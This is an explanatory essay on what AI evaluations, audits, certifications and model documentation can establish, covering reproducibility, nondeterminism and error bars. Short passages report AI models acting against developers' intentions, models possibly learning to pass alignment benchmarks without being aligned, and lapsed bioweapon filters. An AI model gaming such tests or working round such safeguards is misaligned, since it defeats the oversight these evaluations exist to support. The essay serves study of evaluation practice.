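# What AI Model Evaluation and Transparency Can Certify, and Why They Cannot Guarantee Safety Everywhere

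## What is claimed when an AI model is called evaluated, audited or certified

AI model evaluation means testing AI systems, today mostly large language models, to find out what they can do and where they fail. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers a written request, called a prompt, with text. Nobody writes its replies in advance or can reliably predict them from the program's internals, so people have to try a model to learn how it behaves. Developers test models before release and publish some of the results, and governments and independent organisations run their own tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that regulators have begun to treat such results as their main empirical basis for oversight.

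The words "evaluated", "audited" and "certified" differ in what is being claimed and who is claiming it. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines and symptoms after they go home. Before launch, the vendor's test team tries 520 prompts meant to draw out dangerous advice, such as a doubled dose of a blood thinner or reassurance about chest pain. (I chose 520 because it is the size of AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts that Kaur uses for worked figures.) No reply fails. What does this result justify telling patients?

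### The words and the people who use them

The test team carried out an evaluation, a procedure that gives a model set inputs or tasks and scores what it does. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain a general vocabulary for such work that applies to household appliances and management systems as well as software. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the nearest term is testing, the determination of one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. "No dangerous reply in 520" is an observation, and it becomes a pass only when someone has defined what counts as passing.

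Evaluations also differ in how directly they measure the harm people care about. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs alone from tests of what people do with the model, such as uplift studies, which compare how well testers do a task with and without it. The 520 prompts test outputs alone, and nobody observed whether patients read or followed the advice. CSET points out that many safety measurements are proxies for the actual risk, often unavoidably, since testers cannot carry out a biological attack to check whether a model helps with one.

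Documentation is the published record of how a developer built and tested a model and what the model is meant for. Common forms are the model card and the system card, which developers publish alongside a release. Usually the developer is the one making the claim, which is "this is what we did and found". If the vendor describes the 520 prompts in a system card, the reader learns more about the test, but the description adds no evidence about the chatbot.

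In an audit, an outsider gathers information about a model or a company and judges it against criteria set before the work began. ISO/IEC's definitions are looser. They allow a company to audit itself, and they count a consultant whom the company hires and controls as part of the company. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reserves the word for independent evaluations in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024). That is the better convention, since most readers who hear "audited" assume that an outsider did the work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to verify the developer's own claims as well as run evaluations. An auditor of the hospital chatbot might confirm that the team ran all 520 prompts, that nobody dropped an awkward one without saying so, and that the version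 tested is the one now answering patients. These checks help readers decide whether to believe the report, and the auditor can do them without giving the chatbot any new prompts.

Certification comes at the end of a longer process, which ISO/IEC call conformity assessment and define as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The process starts with testing or auditing the object. A review of the findings follows, then a decision on whether they demonstrate that the object meets the requirements, and finally a statement that it does, called an attestation. An attestation is a declaration if the provider issues it about its own product. It is a certification only if it comes from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. The chatbot's vendor can therefore declare and an outside body can certify, but the ISO/IEC vocabulary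 has no term for a statement by the hospital, as the customer. Accreditation attests to the competence of the certifier and does not concern the chatbot.

What a certificate shows depends on the "specified requirements" it was issued against. ISO/IEC define a requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated, and it can be detailed or general. A vendor could earn a genuine certificate for keeping an incident log, but that certificate would not show whether the chatbot's advice is sound. Every attestation also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers. ISO/IEC add in a note that the assurance a certificate conveys is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. They also define surveillance (repeated checks to keep a certificate valid), suspension and withdrawal, which are needed because a certificate that was true when issued can become false.

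Evaluation, auditing and certification are meant to produce assurance, which NTIA describes as "justified confidence" that a system works in context in a trustworthy fashion and as its makers claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived them about something material, and in January 2026 they judged the two highest levels not yet feasible. They also borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors actually take on.

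Developers, government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, nonprofits such as METR, and commercial testing and certification firms such as UL Solutions all do this work. They do not yet share a settled method. The US standards agency NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, issued a best-practice document for evaluators but left the interpretation of results outside its scope. Readers therefore often have to work out for themselves what a result means.

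### A template for the claim

Any evaluation claim, whoever makes it, can be written in one form:

*This model version, in this set-up, on these tasks, for these people, in this period, met this criterion.*

Most of the slots correspond to parts of an evaluation identified in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to identify the system by name and version and to record whether it is a base model or one trained further for a purpose. The set-up, which they call the operational context, includes how the testers reached the model (directly or through a consumer app), its settings, the tools available to it and how much computation it could use. The task comes with a source of inputs, either a fixed list or prompts that testers improvise. For the last slot, Carro and colleagues distinguish the criterion,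 meaning what counts as a good reply, from the metric, the number used as a proxy for it. People often confuse the two, and then they can no longer ask whether the number was a fair measure of the goal.

The slots for people and period come from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers studies of a system's effects in the world, a subject Carro and colleagues leave aside. In these trials, some participants get access to an AI system and others do not. A table in the guidelines lists what researchers may and may not conclude from a sound study. They may apply the result to a defined target context under stated conditions, but they may not infer "universal applicability across all users, tasks, organizations, or future model generations". The guidelines were written for experiments with human participants, but the restriction should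 apply at least as strictly to tests without them.

With the slots filled in, the claim about the hospital chatbot reads like this:

*In March 2026, version 2.1 of the chatbot, running with the hospital's instructions and its library of patient leaflets, gave one reply to each of 520 English prompts about medicines and symptoms, which staff wrote in the manner of adult patients, and two clinicians judged none of the replies dangerous by a written definition.*

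Without its limits, it reads like this:

*The chatbot does not give dangerous advice.*

The short sentence makes a much stronger claim than the long one it seems to summarize. Each omitted limit extends the claim to cases that nobody examined, such as the update that the vendor installs in April, the parent asking about an infant, the patient who writes in Polish, or the anxious user who asks the same thing six times. With every limit removed, the claim becomes a universal guarantee that the property holds for every user, task and future condition. The criterion also tends to broaden, from "not dangerous by a written definition" to "safe".

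The tense has also changed. The long sentence reports something that happened, which an auditor with the records could check. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim is truthful, for example about results already obtained, from validation, which can apply to claims about future use and confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. Establishing that a claim about a hospital chatbot is plausible for a specific use is worthwhile, but it provides much less than a guarantee.

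Reports of evaluations often omit the limits of what was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5 percent of the abstracts (95 percent confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9) drew conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the particular models tested. Only 18.4 percent of the papers whose full text they examined stated when the evaluation took place. They illustrate the problem with a made-up clinical study. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper turns this into a headline about AI. The newspaper's readers never learn that the researchers tested only one small model, GPT-4o mini, with its reasoning mode off and no tools or web search. Here the omission exaggerates a bad result, but it can exaggerate a good one just as easily. The 52.5 percent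 estimate covers academic papers, and the rate in developers' own safety reports could be quite different.

Evaluators sometimes state the limits of their work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a disclaimer in which evaluators called their findings preliminary and a "partial assessment" of a particular model version at a particular time. Such a disclaimer is useful only if people repeat it when they cite the findings.

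Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold AI documentation products to hospitals and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, Healthcare Dive reported. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals used the products. The Texas attorney general argued that the company's figures were inaccurate and might have misled those hospitals, while the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The two sides settled in September 2024, on terms that include disclosure requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). To judge the claimed rate, a buyer would have needed to know what made a hallucination severe, who looked for hallucinations, and whether the 100,000 were notes, sentences or patients.

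### Showing a failure and showing that there is none

Proving that the chatbot has at least one failure requires very different evidence from proving that it has none. Let D be the set of all cases that a claim covers, and T the set of cases that somebody has tested. A single dangerous reply in T proves that D contains a failure, because T is part of D. Finding no failures in T proves only that T contains none, unless T and D are the same set because the testers tried every case.

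Testers can sometimes check every case. A telephone menu with forty fixed recordings has forty cases, and someone can listen to them all. This method doesn't work for a chatbot that accepts free text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10<sup>74</sup> twenty-word messages, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Passing 520 test prompts, or even 520 million, therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot will pass the next one.

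Even for a prompt in T, one acceptable reply may not mean the next will be acceptable, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which two models, Qwen and Gemma, were given a set of safety prompts five times each and then up to 150 times. Of the 4,923 prompts that drew no unsafe reply from Qwen in the first five runs, 790 (16.0 percent) drew at least one in later runs. For Gemma, it was 214 of 5,610 (3.8 percent). The hospital's testers took only one reply per prompt, so they know that those 520 replies were acceptable, but not whether the model would answer the same prompts acceptably every time.

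In the same experiment, running the tests more than five times doubled the number of Qwen prompts known to cause failures, from 771 to 1,554, but the overall share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent. Five runs were enough to measure how often the model failed, though they missed half of the prompts now known to make it fail. Finite testing is much better suited to measuring how often a model fails than to establishing whether it ever will.

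Kaur's argument depends on this difference. A harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce it, but no run of clean results, however long, can prove that the model can't. The failure has to be real, and scorers make mistakes. A clinician might misread sound advice from the chatbot and flag it as harmful. A single failure also doesn't show how often such replies occur. Kaur shows that where failures would be common if the model were bad, a long run without any is stronger evidence about frequency than a single failure. The hospital's 520 acceptable replies support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the chatbot fails on fewer than about 0.6 percent of prompts like these, provided the prompts behave as independent trials.

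## What documentation establishes

The hospital's 0.6 percent figure is useful to readers only if they know that there were 520 prompts, who wrote them, and how the clinicians judged the replies. Nobody can learn these things by using the chatbot, so readers depend on what the vendor publishes. The documents AI developers publish have changed a good deal since 2019.

### From model cards to risk reports

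Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. The model's makers would write down what it was for, which uses they advised against, and how well it performed for different groups of people, because a good average can hide bad results for a minority. If nine tenths of the patients in a test are light-skinned, a program that reads photographs of skin lesions could be right for 97 percent of them and only 77 percent of everyone else, and still be right 95 percent of the time overall. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for data, the datasheet, which records how people collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for.

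*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the model card as the most widely adopted format of its kind. The name now covers much more than Mitchell proposed. Companies use "model card" and "system card" almost interchangeably for long reports on new models, which often include results from tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

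Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is the public version, while Mythos is for vetted users and blocks fewer requests in fields such as biology. The card covers tests in seven areas and identifies the version tested. Some of the weapons tests used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

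A risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date. Anthropic publishes one periodically and uses each new system card to explain whether the latest model changes the overall assessment of risk. For each kind of catastrophe in its February 2026 report, Anthropic discussed the relevant models, their capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk.

### What readers can do with a document

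Outsiders can hold an author to a published claim. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company discovered that its filters against biological weapons help had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access. Staff who read the most suspicious transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August Anthropic revised the rating to "low" and acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

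Without the February report, outsiders would have had no rating to compare with the new one. But disclosure does not make a statement true. For six months, anyone who cited the February report was repeating a rating that Anthropic now considers too favourable.

When a developer publishes its evidence as well as its conclusion, readers can dispute the reasoning between them. In the same February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR objected to the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

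Documents with a fixed list of fields also make omissions easy to see. If the hospital's vendor had to report results by patient age, the row for children would be empty, because staff wrote all 520 prompts as adults would. *Evaluation Cards* applies this idea to 5,816 models and about 100,000 published results. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the expected documentation. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually could not compare it with anyone else's. Software gathered much of this information, so some of the blanks may be details that a developer published where the software did not look.

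A list of fields cannot reveal an incident that nobody mentioned. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, since Anthropic had disclosed alarming things that it was free to withhold. His favourable view depended on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the report alone.

Complete documentation also doesn't show that a model is safe. In an earlier system card, for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced people trying to do harm. That disclosure is valuable, but it describes a danger. McCaslin and colleagues note that their own standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. They also recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars. A form requesting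 those figures would have been complete despite the manipulation.

### Scores for disclosure and for promises

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of how much developers disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself and its release, and what happens once people use it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

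The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. All four scored poorly, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies also became more secretive. Wan and colleagues found cases of companies no longer disclosing information they had disclosed before, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent.

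Companies did comparatively well at disclosing that they had run evaluations but poorly at explaining them. They often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat a test, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions may remember the answers. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that a buyer can find out how IBM built its model, but not that the model is nearly seven times safer than one from xAI.

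A second exercise from December 2025 assessed the promises companies make in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored each one from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so much of the gap is not due to unsolved science.

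The companies' plans for treating risk were weakest on "assurance processes", which are meant to provide positive evidence that a system is safe when security measures and filters are not enough, especially against the risk that people lose control of it. The median score for these processes was 6 percent. No company gave evidence that its processes would meet the required thresholds. OpenAI scored highest on that criterion, at 50 percent, for describing what such processes should ensure, though Stelling and colleagues regarded its list more as goals for the model's behaviour than as measurable thresholds. The other eleven companies scored 10 percent or less.

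Vague promises also weaken the first use of documentation, because a developer can't break a promise to do what seems appropriate. The frameworks contained many phrases like "may consider", and none set a measurable limit for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. This matters legally in California, where a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

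These scores are limited because they measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well if it fully describes a bad process, or score badly if it follows a good one without publishing it. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored.

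### Do the results support the conclusion?

A company can publish its test results and its conclusion without explaining how one supports the other. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of doing this. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests of o3, which did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. These results look like evidence of danger, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 was still below that threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

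Reporting standards are meant to close this gap. The most detailed is STREAM (McCaslin et al.), which has 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A developer has to explain what threat a test is relevant to and what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It has to describe the questions, the scoring, the exact model version and the techniques used to get good performance from the model. It also has to report the statistical uncertainty and the number of runs, compare the model with human experts or explain why it has not, and state what would show its conclusion to be false.

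The hospital's vendor could easily give the number of prompts and describe the two clinicians. It would also have to report how often the clinicians agreed and how many dangerous replies would have stopped the launch. If it never set that limit, it should report that too.

Other standards cover different parts of the work. *Evaluation Cards* collects existing records automatically and marks what is missing, so that developers do not have to fill in another form. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire about the test itself, grouped into context, scope, structure, method and alignment. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of results designed for reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. *Audit Cards* (2025) calls for documenting who the evaluators are, the scope of their work, their methods, the access they had, the integrity of the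 process and how others reviewed it. Most of the existing reports examined for that paper left out the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. AEF-1, a standard mentioned in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports were among the most detailed available at the time and predated the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria applied, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers got the best performance from the model, and stating what would falsify the conclusion.

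One example shows how much a missing detail can matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of practical virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a harder, recommended version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI reported the format it used, but a reader would have needed to know that the easier one might hide an improvement.

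### The finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 system card is a good test of whether the criticism still holds. In it, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can functionally substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

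Unlike many of the 2025 reports, the card gives reasons for its finding. Anthropic found that the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment, is badly calibrated on technical matters and makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. Outside and in-house experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond textbooks, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which is close to the definition of CB-2, so readers can see what sort of rating would have counted against the finding.

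The card also includes contrary evidence. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with someone skilled at using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had a plant disease specialist. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and Anthropic accepted that the teams without a specialist had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

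I would not put much weight on this exercise in either direction. There are ten ways to place two specialist teams among five ranks, so even if specialists had taken the top two places, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they were uneasy that so much depended on so few people. For example, if a third of all qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, a panel of three would still include none of them about 30 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that readers of earlier model cards could clearly interpret only the automatically graded question-and-answer tests, because companies gave too little information about the rest. The CB-2 finding depends mostly on the kind of human judgment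 that is hardest to interpret from outside.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on an automated test of RNA sequence design. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, whereas the model had two hours of tool use and a text budget of about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Their strongest complaint was that they could find no sign of an independent assessment of the chemical and biological conclusion, although METR had tested the model for risks from autonomous research.

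The 2025 form of the criticism mostly fails here, because Anthropic explained its reasoning well enough for outsiders to follow it and find weak points. The evidence is still thin, and the reviewers' agreement adds less than it might seem to, because they had only the evidence Anthropic had published.

The finding also depends on where Anthropic drew the line. The Next Web reports that the threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and that by August 2026 Anthropic had changed it to cover models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In its August risk report, the company said its models might give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Someone who reads only that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross CB-2" could easily conclude that it would not help much with a new weapon, but Anthropic has not claimed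 that.

### Evidence before verification

In 2026, a series of incidents in which AI models acted against their developers' intentions led some researchers and company leaders to call for slower AI development. People then began to discuss how outside evaluators could verify companies' commitments to slow down and audit their safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there is not yet much to audit, at least on the risk of losing control of AI. The companies' claims are too general to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company can report good results on an alignment benchmark, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

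Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone concentrates on verification. Investigators would form hypotheses about risk, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they would not have to trust them to get every difficult scientific judgment right.

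She expects this to help companies learn from each other, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. It would also let in scientists who have less to gain from fast development. It would expose weak evaluators too, because a careless or overly friendly evaluator who publishes only a verdict is hard to distinguish from a good one.

Developers have reasons to hold some evidence back. In a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Internal reviewers could see the removed passages, and Anthropic planned to show them to some outside reviewers. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR described its methods for investigating an incident involving OpenAI and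 Hugging Face but did not publish its prompts or code.

The misuse objection is strong for some material, such as a working method for bypassing a weapons filter. Canada's AI safety institute, in a post summarised by UK AISI, recommends withholding sensitive datasets and details of attacks while stating an evaluation's purpose and method openly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the sensitive details to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. Either approach would still let developers publish a lot that does not help anyone build a weapon, such as how many experts took part or what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

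The commercial objection is harder to overcome, because the benefit Cotra puts first is that competitors would learn how a company trains and monitors its models. A company might gladly share a safety method but refuse if explaining it would reveal how it builds its products. At present, the company usually decides what to disclose. Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal records to review its August risk report. The model objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published them with the report.

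## What a reproducible result establishes

Suppose the hospital's vendor publishes everything about its test: the 520 prompts, the chatbot's settings, the script that sent the prompts and the clinicians' definition of a dangerous reply. Other people can then run the test, and what they learn depends on how much of the original they keep the same.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, distinguishes three checks in *Artifact Review and Badging*. A result is repeatable if the researchers who got it can reliably get it again. It is reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if an independent group can get it with its own materials. Older papers may use "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way around, because ACM's *New Changes to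 Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped their meanings.

If the vendor's staff send the 520 prompts again and still see no dangerous reply, the first result is less likely to have been luck. But repeating the test won't reveal a mistake they make every time, such as using a script that cuts off the end of each reply before the clinicians read it.

Next, the hospital's engineers run the vendor's script on the vendor's prompts. They will find out if the vendor left out a step, misreported a setting or miscounted. They may also find the bug in the script, but only if they read the code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that an undetected error in code can produce the same wrong result again.

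Finally, a second team writes its own prompts and script and recruits its own clinicians. If it also finds no dangerous replies, the result probably doesn't depend on the vendor's code, an easy choice of prompts or two lenient clinicians. If it finds some, the reason may be hard to identify because the prompts, script and clinicians have all changed. The National Academies committee cautioned that a single failed replication does not conclusively refute the original claim.

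Language models rarely give the same reply twice word for word, so anyone checking a result needs to decide beforehand what counts as a match. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends preset margins, such as requiring the new score to fall within two standard deviations of the original average.

Many published results cannot be checked because nobody else can run the test. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with materials that looked usable, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times or until it had spent $500. It fully reproduced none of them and partly reproduced two. In one of the failures,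 the original paper had reported that models translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9 percent of the time. The new runs gave a 95 percent interval of 45.6 to 55.3 percent.

That gap doesn't prove that the first figure was wrong, because the original paper named the model only as GPT-4, and Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which version to use. Even among papers with an ACM badge for reusable materials, about half did not meet the badge's requirements a year later.

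### Why the same test gives different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

Language models often give different replies to the same request, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different replies when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

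The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. In a separate trial, though, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

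These differences can change the final score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common low-precision number format, one model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. At higher precision, the variation disappeared. On a 500-question test, the same model varied by only about 1 point even at low precision.

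People who run the same benchmark also set it up differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. All four word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Agents are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Their scores depend more on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software faults, changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some tests use a second language model to grade the answers or play a customer, and the choice of that model can also shift the score noticeably.

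The company that hosts a model can affect the result. Epoch AI found hosts that cut replies short or returned empty ones. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so "low", "medium" and "high" all performed the same. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune the systems that train and run AI models, a safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 of the 20 tasks. Its average covers only the other 10, which readers can't tell from the average alone.

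A result can also be hard to reproduce because developers update models and withdraw old ones, sometimes without changing the name. Angermeir and colleagues found that at least four of the 18 papers they examined used models that had since been withdrawn. In another, a prompting method that had originally improved summaries of Python and PHP code made them worse when rerun on the version of GPT-3.5 that was still available. Evaluators can reduce this problem but not remove it. *InfraBench* (2026) tested only fixed versions and excluded services that switch between models without notice. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) published its stored measurements, so others can at least redo the analysis after the models have changed.

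### The error on a pass rate

Every score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of questions that could have been in it. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

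Suppose model A gets 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, and model B gets 74 percent. A's standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 198), or 2.8 points, and B's is 3.1. The standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 3.1²), or 4.2 points, so the 95 percent interval for A's lead runs from about −2 to +14 points. Because that interval includes zero, we can't tell from these scores which model is better. Epoch AI saw the same range, 74 to 80 percent, when it gave a single model different prompts and temperatures.

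A reader who has the results for each question can estimate the difference between the models more precisely. Many of the same questions are probably hard for both models, so comparing their scores question by question removes some of the noise. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.0 points and the interval runs from 0.1 to 11.9, which just excludes zero. Developers therefore have a practical reason to publish results for each question as well as totals.

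The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Some tests ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into ten languages. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large. If the hospital's 520 prompts were really 52 situations, each worded in ten ways, they would contain much less information than 520 separate situations. (The formula is also no use for the hospital's result, since with no failures it gives an error of zero. The 0.6 percent bound comes from a different calculation.)

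Repeating a test many times removes only part of the error in its score. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies evenly, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so may change the model's behavior.

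### How much agents vary

Agents have more opportunities to diverge between runs because each step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, one model's scores ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent.

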